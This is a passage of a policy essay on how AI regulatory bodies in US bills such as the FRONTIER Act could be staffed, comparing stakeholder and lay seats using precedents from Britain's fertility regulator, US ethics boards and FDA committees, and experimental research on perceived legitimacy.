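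The main argument for the model is that it gives binding decisions to people who have no stake in them. A platform's representative on the Code Council could have argued for a weak code but could not have voted on whether it became law. Responsibility would also have been fairly clear, since the Bennet-Welch bill required the commission to record every vote, and voters could have held the president and senators to account for the commissioners they chose. Commissioners would have worked full time and had time to read the evidence, whereas members of the Code Council, which was to meet at least once a month, would have had other jobs.

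Opponents objected that the appointments would be political. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2023), a trade group that campaigned against the Warren-Graham bill, warned of an agency "that can be used at the political whims" of whoever held power. Its members had a commercial interest in avoiding a new regulator, but the concern is reasonable. The limit of three commissioners per party is a weaker safeguard than it looks because, under the Bennet-Welch bill, three commissioners made a quorum and vacancies did not reduce the powers of those who remained. A president could have appointed three members of one party, left the other two seats empty, and still had a working commission. The section on commissioners also set no conditions for removing one, so a five-year term might have protected members less than it seemed to.

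Dividing seats by party also does not ensure a balance of interests. Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, agreed on licensing AI, as did Warren and Graham. Five commissioners split three to two between the parties might all favour the same side in a dispute between AI developers and the workers their products replace.

A new agency could also duplicate the work of existing ones, whoever ran it. Techdirt raised this objection to the Warren-Graham commission, arguing that it would mostly do work that already belonged to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The sponsors intended some overlap. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office promised "concurrent jurisdiction" in *Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech* (2023), meaning that the FTC and the Justice Department would enforce the new law alongside the commission. Overlap can be useful if one agency becomes too close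 to the companies, but those companies then have to deal with several authorities that may interpret the same rule differently.

### Two bills that gave interests a place

Two other 2023 bills would have created advisory bodies and specified the backgrounds or interests their members should represent, though neither would have required licenses for AI models. The National AI Commission Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, Ken Buck and Anna Eshoo, would have created a temporary 20-member commission to recommend how the United States should regulate AI. Its members were to come from computer science, civil society, industry and the workforce, and government, with Democrats and Republicans each choosing ten. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar proposed a committee to advise the Commerce Department on standards for certifying AI systems used in especially consequential decisions. Companies would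 have certified their own systems against those standards.

Lieu's commission would have asked broad questions, including whether the country needed a new regulator, and then disbanded. The Thune-Klobuchar committee would have helped officials with the details of a scheme Congress had already chosen. A trade association would probably have found the committee more useful, because a small change in a standard can save its members a lot of money. The commission would have given unions and civil-rights groups a better chance to argue about what the law should cover.

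Neither would have had approval power, nor would the Code Council or California's CalCompute consortium. American drafters were willing to seat a range of interests on advisory bodies, but mostly preferred officials or experts for binding decisions. California's Board, with its industry and open-source seats, was a partial exception.

### From an independent body to the Energy Department

In 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. MacKenzie reports in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* that the bill would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems for testing before release, and would penalize those who refused. The tests would cover the risks of people using a system as a weapon or losing control of it. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill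 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and that some of the tests could be classified.

The senators gave this programme to the Department of Energy, which runs the national nuclear laboratories, instead of the independent body they had proposed two years earlier. The department has experience with secret and dangerous technology, and using it avoids the delay of building a new agency. But the department is headed by a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss. The programme would therefore be more independent of the companies than of the White House, and classified testing would make it harder for outsiders to judge its work.

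### Licensed auditors in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would put one official, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in charge of most of the new rules. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote, and the post would have no party limit or fixed term.

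The government would license auditors, not AI developers. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization". The auditor would examine how well the company controls catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally, and would report at least every six months. Smaller frontier developers that exceed lower thresholds would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety rules. They would also file an annual disclosure statement and pay a fee, but would not have to wait for approval.

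Much of the bill's attention to independence therefore concerns private firms. To get a licence, an auditor must show that it is independent of the AI industry and report where its money comes from. It can lose the licence if it stops being independent. The developer would still choose its auditor from the licensed firms, which gives the auditor a commercial reason to be agreeable. As a check on this, the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time and can revoke an auditor's licence if a model it verified turns out not to be acceptably safe. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would also report every year on how independent the auditors are. But auditors would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm.

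The bill also requires the Under Secretary to set up procedures for forming expert panels on particular catastrophic risks. These panels would advise on whether to grant or revoke auditors' licences. The bill leaves the choice of panel members to later regulations. Other outsiders could comment on draft rules, and any member of the public could report a safety incident. The Under Secretary "shall" review incident reports from developers and "may" review those from the public.

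The auditors' central task would require value judgements as well as technical ones. Under the bill, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. An auditor can estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, but deciding whether faster drug research justifies that risk requires weighing one group's gain against another group's danger. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for these assessments, but private firms would make the judgement in each case, and the bill does not require them to consult the people affected.

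The Commerce Secretary would have the most drastic power, which is to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need their agreement. One person can act within hours, while a commission might first have to assemble a quorum. But that person can also act, or decline to act, for political reasons without having to persuade a colleague.

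The bill grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026. That draft would have written the Commerce Department's existing AI centre into law and let it license the auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The technology trade group NetChoice objected that the audits could put trade secrets at risk, while AI safety groups supported the measure. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, on LessWrong, predicts that the revised bill would produce an "unprepared, underpowered office" with fewer resources than the centre would have had, and doubts that its head would be especially capable. An office with too few staff would have to rely heavily on the auditors it supervised.

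LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with some provisions also going to the Science Committee.

### A council with parents and young people

Senator Marsha Blackburn's 2026 draft AI bill comes closer than the others to giving ordinary people a place, because it includes a council with parents and young people among its members. These seats are closer to lay seats if the members join as individuals rather than as delegates of an organisation. A sixteen-year-old who uses a chatbot every day could describe its effects better than most commissioners, but the council would still need someone to explain how the chatbot works.

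## How do lay seats work, and what would one require on an AI body?

A law that reserves seats for outsiders, as Senator Blackburn's draft bill might, has to define who counts as an outsider. Regulators of medicine and research have used such definitions for decades. Britain's fertility regulator has a lay majority. US research ethics boards must include a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has advisory committees with seats for consumer representatives, who are closer to stakeholders than to lay members.

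### A lay majority at Britain's fertility regulator

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) licenses fertility clinics and embryo research throughout the UK. *The Authority*, a schedule to the 1990 Act that created it, lists three groups of insiders:

- registered doctors
- people concerned with keeping or using eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body
- people directly concerned with commissioning or funding research of that kind

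Nobody who has ever belonged to one of these groups can be chair or deputy chair. Insiders must hold at least one-third but fewer than half of the other seats. The HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026) define a lay member as anyone who has never belonged to any of the three groups.

A board of 13 has 11 seats besides the chair and deputy, so four or five members must be insiders and at least eight must be lay. The HFEA's *Minutes of Authority meeting* (2025) record eight lay and five professional members present in September 2025, which fits these limits.

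Keeping insiders out of the chair matters because the chair approves the agenda, appoints the committees and breaks tied votes. A third of the members make a quorum, but the chair may refuse to hold a vote if most of that quorum are professionals.

Lay members vote on everything the board decides, including its policies and its code of practice for clinics. A Licence Committee of up to seven handles complex or controversial licences. Its members may not abstain, and a tied vote means the applicant gets no licence. A legal adviser attends every meeting, and scientific advisers come when the chair wants them. Advisers cannot vote, but if the committee rejects their advice it must record why. Members attend regular training on regulatory law, human rights and fertility treatment. However, the HFEA sets no lay quota for this committee, so a lay majority on the board does not guarantee one on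 the committee. An AI board that worked through committees would need to extend its lay quota to them.

HFEA lay members come from outside the field, but they are rarely ordinary citizens. The government's recruitment pack, *Members of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA)* (2026), asked all applicants for a strong career record "at a senior level". That would probably exclude a call-centre agent, though a retired head teacher could qualify. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Member of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA)* (2024) advertised three lay seats: one for a patient advocate, one for a lawyer, and one for someone with a background in genetics or statistics who was not a doctor and did not work with embryos.

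A panel interviews the candidates, and ministers choose from those it considers suitable. Terms last up to three years. Members receive £7,883 a year for three days' work a month, or about £219 a day.

The HFEA's definition of "lay" rules people out for work in the field and little else. It does not exclude a patient advocate employed by a campaign group, or someone who only owns shares in a chain of clinics. The Act covers shareholders through a separate rule, under which a member with an interest in a licence must disclose it and normally take no part in the decision. A decision made in breach of this rule is void. Parliament chose broader wording for the regulator of organs and tissue. *The human tissue authority*, the schedule that set up that body, requires that at least half the members have never had "a professional interest" in any activity within the body's remit. The phrase would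 transfer easily to AI, but officials would have to decide whether a lobbyist or a technology lawyer has such an interest.

### One non-scientist and one outsider on US ethics boards

In the United States, much of the research on human subjects needs approval from an institutional review board. Universities and hospitals usually run their own. The Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2020) requires each board to have at least five members. At least one must have "primary concerns" in nonscientific areas. At least one must have no other affiliation with the institution and no immediate family member affiliated with it.

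Because these are separate requirements, a board can satisfy both without having a lay member. A hospital's own lawyer counts as a non-scientist but depends on the hospital for her salary. A biologist from another university counts as unaffiliated but is likely to look at a study much as the researchers do. An AI law meant to seat real outsiders has to require that the same person meet both requirements.

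Guidance from HHS, the US health department, interprets affiliation broadly enough to include part-time staff, current students, unpaid consultants and most volunteers. A patient or former student can still be unaffiliated. By the same logic, a ChatGPT subscriber has no affiliation with OpenAI.

Federal agencies have disagreed about who counts as a non-scientist. HHS asks whether someone's training, background and occupation would incline them to see research from outside a biomedical or behavioural discipline. The FDA, which has a near-identical rule for the trials it regulates, looks for people with little or no scientific or medical training. It would not count a nurse as a non-scientist, even if she is also a lawyer.

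HHS's *Recommendation on IRB Membership and Definition of Non-scientist* contains a federal advisory committee's 2011 request that the agencies agree on one flexible standard for who counts as a non-scientist. Under that standard, a board could count a long-serving primary school teacher with advanced training in psychology as a non-scientist, and a lawyer specialising in biomedical patents as a scientist. The committee wanted at least one member who did not identify with the researchers. That is a sensible aim for an AI body too, since a mathematics degree from thirty years ago does not make someone an insider, but a regulator would find a person's sympathies much harder to check than their employment.

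The non-scientist's presence matters more than her vote. *Quorum* (2025), training material from the University of California San Diego, reproduces rules that require a majority of members at a full meeting, including at least one non-scientist. The unaffiliated member does not have to attend. Approval requires a majority of those present. On a board of five with three members present, two scientists can outvote the non-scientist, but they cannot hold the vote without her.

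The membership rule requires no training and sets no fee, though HHS allows boards to pay unaffiliated members and does not regard the payment as a conflict of interest. The rule also sets no recruitment procedure, so the institution can choose the outsiders who review its own research. That would be hard to accept on an AI board, where it would let a company such as OpenAI pick the lay members who check its work.

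### The FDA's consumer representatives

The FDA's advisory committees assess drugs, vaccines and medical devices, but the agency makes the final decision, according to its *Questions and Answers Regarding Advisory Committee Membership*. The committees combine experts with representatives, whose roles the agency describes in *Advisory Committee Membership Types* and *Request for Nominations for Individuals and Consumer Organizations for Advisory Committees* (2025).

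| Member | Main qualification | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific expert | Technical expertise and experience with complex data | Yes |
| Consumer representative | Active in consumer or community organisations, and able to analyse technical data | Yes on drug, vaccine and blood-product committees, no on most device panels |
| Industry representative | Speaks for the regulated industry, not for one company | No |

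The Digital Health Advisory Committee is an exception to the device panels' practice that matters for AI. The FDA's device centre handles the committee, but the FDA (2023) asked for nominations for a voting consumer representative.

Anyone may nominate themselves as an FDA consumer representative, but only consumer organisations vote on the candidates. The FDA sends these organisations a ballot with at least two names, and the winner normally serves for up to four years. Nominees must disclose their shareholdings, jobs and research grants. They should already understand research design and be able to judge whether a product is safe and effective. The FDA's 2025 notice does not mention training or pay.

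The head teacher would fail this test unless she was active in a consumer group and could read trial data. The seat's legal status is also unusual. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nominations of voting members of standing advisory committees*, voting members serve as individuals and not for any organisation, but the FDA expects the consumer representative to present the consumer perspective and act as a link with consumer organisations. No group can tell the representative how to vote. She is still much closer to a civil-society member than to a lay one, because consumer groups elected her and her ties to them qualified her for the seat.

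Some consumer groups think the FDA chooses the wrong people as consumer representatives. The National Center for Health Research's *Advisory Committee Consumer Reps Often Fail To Represent Consumer Interests* reports a coalition's complaint that these seats often go to patients, health professionals and people with industry ties who do not share consumers' priorities. This complaint would not apply to a lay member, who does not represent a constituency.

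In 2025 the FDA announced that, where the law allowed, it would stop employees of regulated companies from serving as official members of its advisory committees. According to pharmaphorum's *New FDA head says no more pharma on advisory committees*, this would probably change little, because a statute requires most of the industry seats and the people in them already have no vote.

### A draft rule for an AI board

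A legislator could not simply copy the HFEA's definition. It excludes people concerned with "using" embryos, and a ban on people who use AI would exclude much of the population. The definition also admits campaigners and shareholders. A rule for an AI board might read as follows:

1. Lay members sit in a personal capacity and take instructions from nobody.
2. A person cannot hold a lay seat if she:
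   - has ever worked mainly on building, testing, studying or selling AI systems
   - has worked in any job for a company that the board's rules cover, or received research money from one, in the past five years
   - owns shares or share options in such a company, except through a diversified fund, or lives with someone who does
   - works for, or helps to run, an organisation that lobbies on AI.
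3. Using AI does not disqualify anyone, and neither does having a job that AI may change.
4. A lay member takes no part in a decision that singles out her or her employer.

**AI company staff.** The lifetime bar on AI professionals follows the HFEA's approach, because people often keep a profession's outlook after they leave it. The bar would exclude from lay seats a retired engineer who knows how a lab works, and a data labeller who knows how carelessly a company can write instructions for grading a model's answers. The engineer could apply for an expert seat, but the labeller could join only if the board also had a seat for workers' organisations. A lab's cook or accountant would wait only five years, because their main tie to the lab is the salary.

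A lifetime bar will exclude more people in AI than in fertility treatment, because few people ever handle embryos, while more and more jobs involve some work on AI systems. The word "mainly" narrows the bar, so a web designer who once added a chatbot to a shop's site could still serve.

Excluding shareholders would rule out relatively few applicants, since most could sell their shares before taking up the seat. The exception for diversified funds keeps people with ordinary pensions, such as the head teacher, eligible. The household clause is harsher. It would exclude a nurse whose husband holds Google share options, even though she cannot make him give them up. But she would also benefit from a decision that raised the value of his options.

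**Funded researchers.** The lifetime bar already excludes AI researchers from lay seats, whoever funds them, and they belong in the expert seats. The funding clause therefore affects people in other fields, such as a historian whose archive project Google paid for. It does not cover money that went to another department of her university, because covering it could exclude whole universities over grants their staff had never heard of.

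A statistician with no AI funding could hold a lay seat, much as the HFEA's 2024 advertisement allowed. She would be very useful, but three statisticians would turn the lay seats into extra expert seats. *Organization and Personnel*, part of the FDA's rules for ethics boards in the eCFR, forbids a board drawn entirely from one profession, and a similar limit on the lay seats would help.

Excluding **paid campaigners** has the most serious drawback. A digital-rights lawyer or a retail workers' union official may know more about AI's harms than all the lay members together, and would be well prepared to argue with a company's experts. But they would bring their organisations' positions, and if the rule admitted them, trade associations would have a fair claim to the same seats. A legislature that adopts this exclusion should therefore create separate civil-society seats, or it will keep the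 companies' best-informed critics off the board. Someone who only pays a subscription to Amnesty International would remain eligible for a lay seat.

**People who use AI.** Excluding users would leave a small group who avoid the technology and may dislike it. The third clause also makes a call-centre agent eligible if her employer is introducing an AI system, because a financial part in the field means income from AI companies, not income that AI might reduce. She may favour strict rules to protect her job, just as a shop owner who saves on wages may favour loose ones, but such stakes are so common that a board without them would hardly resemble the public. If the board had to decide on her own employer's system, the fourth clause would keep her out.

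### Finding people who can serve

The selection method can exclude people whom the eligibility rule allows to apply. Requiring a senior career, as the HFEA does, would exclude the call-centre agent. The board could instead advertise the seats, check that applicants can follow and question a plain summary of a technical paper, and then draw lots among those who pass.

A lottery stops a governor or minister from choosing reliably friendly outsiders. It also makes the members more likely to resemble the population, though three people can't resemble it closely. But drawing from volunteers leaves out everyone who lacks the time or confidence to apply. The government also can't choose a good candidate over an adequate one, which is a loss on a board with approval power.

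Blackburn's proposed council could use the same eligibility test for its parents and young people. That would exclude a parent employed by a child-safety campaign, who might well be a more effective member than a parent without such a job. Whether to apply the test should therefore depend on the council's purpose.

Pay matters more for lay members than for most others, because no employer sends them. A call-centre agent could hardly afford an unpaid seat like those on the EU's Advisory Forum. Three days a month at the HFEA's rate would be a modest expense for a state. The HFEA's regular training and non-voting advisers would also suit an AI board, since lay members could ask an adviser for an explanation without giving the adviser a say in the decision.

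Secrecy is a more awkward problem because some of the tests in Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill could be classified, and a lay member who can't see the results can't judge them. The US Department of Energy (DOE) would run those tests. According to its *Unaffiliated IRB Member*, when one of DOE's ethics boards reviews classified research, the unaffiliated member must come from outside government and hold a security clearance. Outsiders can evidently serve on secret work, though vetting takes time and will exclude some applicants.

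### Three lay seats out of nine

Suppose a board like California's has three lay members, four specialists (in weapons, AI safety, infrastructure security and academic AI research), one industry member and one open-source member. It needs five votes to approve a rule. In a second version, two more academics replace two of the lay members, leaving one lay member and six specialists.

| Alliance | With three lay seats | With one lay seat |
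|---|---|---|
| Specialists alone | 4 votes, fails | 6 votes, passes |
| Specialists, industry and open source | 6 votes, passes | 8 votes, passes |
| Specialists and lay members | 7 votes, passes | 7 votes, passes |
| Industry, open source and lay members | 5 votes, passes | 3 votes, fails |
| Lay members alone | 3 votes, fails | 1 vote, fails |

With one lay seat, the specialists can approve anything they agree on, and the lay member affects the result only when the specialists are divided. With three lay seats, the specialists need at least one other member's vote. The three lay members can't approve anything alone, and the rest of the board can still outvote them.

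If the four specialists, three lay members and two industry-side members each vote as a bloc, any two blocs can approve a rule but none can do so alone. The three blocs therefore have equal power despite their different sizes. The Shapley–Shubik index, a standard measure of voting power, is calculated by adding the blocs to an alliance one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and counting how often each bloc brings the total to the required five votes. With three lay seats, each bloc does so in two of the six orders, but with one lay seat, the specialists do so in all six.

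The lay members will often split, because no organisation coordinates them. The specialists would need to persuade only one of the three, while the industry and open-source members would need all three, or one specialist for each lay member they failed to persuade. Three lay seats would therefore weaken the specialists' control without giving industry an easy majority.

The lay members would need two allies to block a rule under the five-vote threshold. If approval took seven votes, they could block a rule alone, but so could any other three members, such as the industry and open-source members with one sympathetic academic.

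A law could give this power to the lay members but not to industry by requiring five votes, including at least one from a lay member. If the three lay members voted together, they could then block a rule that all six of their colleagues supported. On the board with one lay seat, the same clause would give a veto to one unelected person, which would be much harder to defend.

A board with only one lay member is also more likely to meet without any. If each member misses one meeting in five, independently of the others, a board with one lay member has none present at 20% of its meetings, compared with 0.8% for a board with three. US ethics boards do not vote unless a non-scientist is present, but an AI board with one lay seat and the same rule would have to postpone a vote whenever its lay member was ill or had a conflict of interest.

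## Which kind of seat makes a body's decisions more legitimate?

The argument for stakeholder seats is that their holders speak for the people a decision affects, while the argument for lay seats is that their holders resemble the public as a whole. Each argument has several steps, some much weaker than others.

Both arguments mainly concern who takes part, which is only one source of legitimacy. Beyers and Arras (2020) distinguish three sources in *Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision-making*. Input legitimacy comes from participation by the people affected or their representatives. Throughput legitimacy comes from a fair procedure, in which members hear different sides, argue with each other and let outsiders see how they reached a decision. Output legitimacy comes from results, such as a rule that works and shares its costs fairly.

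A body can have one of these kinds of legitimacy without the others. If a board seats developers, unions and consumers but its chair circulates each draft only an hour before the vote, it has good input but poor procedure. A closed panel of engineers might write a rule that prevents a disaster, but the panel's legitimacy would rest on that result alone.

### The argument from affected interests

The argument for stakeholder seats has three premises. People should have a say in decisions that affect them. Millions of people can't sit on a board, but organisations can speak for them. And the organisations answer to the people they speak for, and those people can replace a representative who speaks for them badly.

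Few people would reject the first premise, but it doesn't help much in choosing nine members, because AI affects nearly everyone. American judges have had the same difficulty applying the Federal Advisory Committee Act's "fairly balanced" rule. *Fairly Balanced* (Brown 2008) describes a 1983 case in which the National Anti-Hunger Coalition sued for a place on a presidential commission on government costs, whose members were nearly all corporate executives. The trial court first ruled against the coalition because the commission's task was narrow and did not directly affect the people the coalition claimed to represent. A few months later, the court reversed its ruling because the commission had begun to address specific benefits those people received.

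In a 1989 case about a food-safety committee, Judge Silberman doubted that courts could decide who counts as a representative of a particular group. He pointed out that everyone eats, so any American on the committee could count as a consumer representative.

The first premise therefore works best for a body with a narrow task. A board that oversees hiring software can identify job applicants and employers as the people with the most at stake. But when a board guards against mass casualties, as California's would have, everyone's life is at stake, so it is harder to say which group has a special claim to a seat.

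Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, gave the classic reason to doubt the second premise. He argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not organise to pursue a common interest, though social scientists had often assumed they would. Even if they all agree on the goal, each of them gets the benefit whether or not she helped to win it, and her own contribution makes no noticeable difference.

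Suppose a rule on AI subscriptions would save 50 million consumers $10 each and cost five companies $80 million each. The consumers would gain $500 million in total and the companies would lose $400 million. But a consumer who gives $20 to the campaign for the rule loses $10 overall even if the rule passes, while a company that spends $2 million on lobbyists is protecting $80 million. The companies will probably be well represented and the consumers may not be, although the consumers have more at stake in total.

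Olson argued that a large group organises only if someone compels its members to contribute or if they receive something that outsiders don't. American veterans' organisations, for example, offered clubs and group insurance, and their political power was a by-product. Olson listed consumers, taxpayers and migrant farm workers among the "forgotten groups" that had no effective lobby. A legislature that gives seats to existing organisations will therefore tend to favour interests that were easy to organise.

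Olson conceded that his theory was not very useful for philanthropic groups, and many groups that campaign on AI are more like charities than trade associations. Such groups may represent the public's views fairly well. *(Inequality in) Interest Group Involvement and the Legitimacy of Policy Making* (Rasmussen and Reher, 2022) cites research in which public-interest groups agreed with the majority of citizens more often than companies and business associations did.

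The third premise is that agreeing with people is different from answering to them. The members of a retail workers' union pay its dues and can normally vote out its leaders. A digital-rights group may have no members. Suppose its board chooses its own successors and three foundations pay its staff. The foundations can stop paying if they dislike its positions, but internet users have no such power. Rasmussen and Reher apply the term "self-appointed representatives" to interest groups in general, but it fits this group much better than it fits the union.

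Brown's distinction between direct and abstract interests is a partial defence of the group. A union represents the direct interests of particular people, while a digital-rights group represents an abstract interest, such as privacy, that many people share. A person doesn't need anyone's authorisation to argue for privacy, and she may argue for it very well. But her seat ensures only that the board hears about privacy, and internet users still have no say of their own.

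The second and third premises are also in tension. When each person's stake is small, few will pay dues, so an organisation that represents them has to rely on donors. As a result, the interests that most need a reserved seat tend to have the representatives with the weakest mandate. A law could reduce this problem by requiring applicants for civil-society seats to disclose how many members they have, who elects their leaders and how much of their income comes from their largest donors.

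### The argument from resemblance

The argument for lay seats is that ordinary citizens resemble the public and have no stake in the outcome, so after studying the evidence they will decide as the public would if it had studied the same evidence.

How closely lay members resemble the public depends first on how many of them there are. If 20% of people belong to some group, a random panel of *n* people has a 0.8ⁿ chance of including none of them. The last column of the table assumes that members of the group are half as likely as others to apply, which makes them only 11% of the applicants from whom officials draw the panel.

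| Panel size | Chance of no member, random draw from the population | Chance of no member, random draw from applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 79% |
| 3 | 51% | 70% |
| 12 | 7% | 24% |
| 100 | About 1 in 5 billion | About 1 in 130,000 |

A random panel needs 14 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one member of the group. The public also contains many such groups. If five groups each make up 20% of the population, independently of one another, a random panel of 12 will miss at least one of them about 30% of the time. Brown notes that committees small enough for serious discussion cannot represent groups in proportion to their numbers.

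A larger panel reduces the effect of chance but does not correct for differences in who applies. A panel of 100 drawn from the applicants in the last column would have about 11 members of the group on average, when it should have 20. On real boards, officials choose most lay members from people who apply, often selecting for qualities that few people have, such as the senior careers that Britain's fertility regulator asks for.

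Even lotteries have this problem, because most people who are invited decline. Germann (2025), in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, reports that only 3% of those invited to a Belgian citizens' panel agreed to attend, and 7% of those invited to an assembly on electoral reform in British Columbia. Such panels often have too many men, older people and well-educated people.

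The claim that lay members have no stake in AI conflicts with the claim that they resemble the public, because so many people have jobs that AI may change or children who use chatbots. An eligibility rule that excluded everyone with a stake would leave members who are not typical of the public.

The claim that a panel decides as an informed public would is the hardest to test. After six months of briefings, the retired head teacher knows much that her neighbours don't, and they have not heard the arguments that changed her mind. Goldberg's *Just Advisory and Maximally Representative* describes the philosopher Cristina Lafont's argument that citizen forums may reduce legitimacy instead of increasing it. Organisers could at least give the same evidence to several random panels. If the panels reached opposite conclusions, they could not all have decided as an informed public would.

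Brown makes the more modest argument that lay people can represent a perspective without mirroring the population. A perspective is the set of questions, concerns and knowledge that come from a shared experience or training. Brown argues that experts and lobbyists who have worked on an issue for years develop blind spots, which lay people with relevant experience can correct. The head teacher can ask how a chatbot affects a classroom without claiming to speak for all teachers, let alone the public.

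Brown would also judge experts and representatives by the perspective each person adds. US agencies tend to assess experts by their qualifications and representatives by their interests, which overlooks scientists' values and lobbyists' knowledge.

Assigning seats by perspective works better for bodies that advise than for bodies with approval power. When a board votes, someone has to decide how many votes each perspective deserves, and the idea of a perspective gives no way to determine that number. Brown found that no more than 14 of roughly 1,000 federal advisory committees had formal power to make decisions in any year from 1997 to 2007.

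### What experiments have found

Researchers have tested how people react to different kinds of participation, mostly by describing an invented decision and varying who took part. These experiments measure whether people accept a decision, not whether they have good reason to. A government could, for example, win acceptance by describing a powerless committee in flattering terms.

Beyers and Arras showed 2,138 Belgian citizens and 228 company leaders a newspaper article about a fictitious EU proposal to require organic packaging for all food. They varied whom the responsible agency had consulted and asked how fair and acceptable the procedure was. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

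| Whom the agency consulted | Citizens | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| A committee of business groups | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| A committee of citizen groups | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Anyone who responded to an open consultation | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| A committee of business and citizen groups | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Citizens rated a committee of business groups no better than no consultation at all. Both citizens and company leaders rated the mixed committee highest, although for company leaders its lead over the open consultation and the business committee was not statistically significant. None of the arrangements made people noticeably more willing to accept the packaging rule. The citizens came from a self-selected panel and only 4.4% of the companies responded, so the averages may not hold for Belgium as a whole.

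Rasmussen and Reher found a similar preference for balance among 9,357 people in Britain, the United States and Germany. They used scenarios about parliamentary hearings on tax cuts for makers of hybrid cars and on limits to sugar in drinks. When parliament invited neither business groups nor cause groups (environmental or consumer organisations), people rated the process almost one point lower on a five-point scale than when it invited both equally. The rating fell by 0.49 points if business groups outnumbered cause groups and by 0.33 if cause groups outnumbered business groups. Giving the outnumbered side the policy it wanted generally did not make up for the drop in rating.

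These results suggest that people object to domination by campaigners too, though somewhat less than to domination by business. They raise doubts about how legitimate people would find a body like the EU's Advisory Forum, where registered non-profits hold about a fifth of the seats, although the experiment did not include academics as a third group.

The best evidence on lay seats is Germann's experiment with 1,308 people in Ireland. Participants read that parliament had made a decision on a universal basic income, either alone or after hearing from a panel of randomly selected citizens. The decision and the panel's recommendation always went against the participant's own view. A panel that closely mirrored the population raised both the perceived fairness of the process and willingness to accept the decision by 0.17, or about 60% of a standard deviation.

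The gain shrank quickly when the panel was less representative. The gain fell to 0.08 when people who disagreed with the participant were over-represented by 5 percentage points, and it disappeared at 20 points. Over-representing university graduates by 5 points reduced the gain in fairness to 0.09.

This is a problem for small boards. If the public is evenly split on a question, three lay members can split two to one at best, which gives one side 67% of the lay seats instead of 50%. That 17-point bias is close to the one that eliminated the gain in Ireland. People may not expect three board members to mirror the country the way a citizens' panel should, but legislators should not assume that the benefits of a large panel carry over to a few lay seats.

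Germann also cites experiments in which the benefit of a citizens' panel disappeared or reversed when politicians ignored its recommendations. The same could happen with lay seats on an advisory body if the deciding authority regularly overrules them.

The evidence on experts is less clear. Rasmussen and Reher describe a study in Germany and Britain in which involving experts and environmental groups in talks on air pollution seemed to increase legitimacy, but the effect was not statistically significant. With AI, the effect may depend largely on who the experts are. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compares public consultations in the United States, Colombia and Australia, reports that the experts governments consult often work for major AI suppliers or have ties to them. People who learn of such ties could well see an expert seat as another industry seat.

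In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg ran the largest recent experiment on AI regulation, asking 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical regulatory proposals (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On average, people preferred government authority to self-regulation by technology companies, but only by about 3 percentage points. Respondents in Brazil slightly preferred self-regulation, and the pooled results showed no clear preference between the two when the AI was used in the workplace. This gives some reason to keep companies from running the regulator, but the experiment did not test seats, so it does not show how people would react to a company holding one seat out of nine.

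None of these studies compared stakeholder seats directly with lay seats. For a small board, the evidence favours a balanced mix of stakeholders, because people can see that both sides are present even if the members don't resemble the population. The case for lay members is stronger on a panel of a hundred, but few legislatures would let such a panel approve technical rules.

### Leaving the choice to elected officials

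A rival view holds that legitimacy comes from elections, rather than from affected interests or resemblance to the public. Every adult has one vote, elected officials appoint and can remove a board's members, and voters can punish officials who choose badly. On this view, a seat for an organisation gives its supporters a second voice, and a lottery gives power to someone voters never chose. The full-time commissioners in the US bills of 2023 would have drawn their authority from elected officials. Judge Silberman's opinion also lends the view some support, because he called the question of who represents consumers "quintessentially political" and thought judges should not decide it.

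One weakness of this view is that voters choose a president or governor on many issues at once, so the result is weak evidence of whom they want overseeing AI. The view also covers only who should appoint members, and gives that official no basis for choosing between a union official, a professor and a head teacher. In the Irish experiment and the three-country one, people considered a decision by parliament more legitimate when others had also taken part.

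A dispute over US vaccine policy illustrates the rival view. In June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed all 17 members of the committee that advises on vaccines and replaced them in roughly two days, according to Your Local Epidemiologist's *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health* (2026), a newsletter that welcomed the court ruling against him. On the rival view, the new committee had as good a claim to legitimacy as the old one because an elected president had chosen Kennedy.

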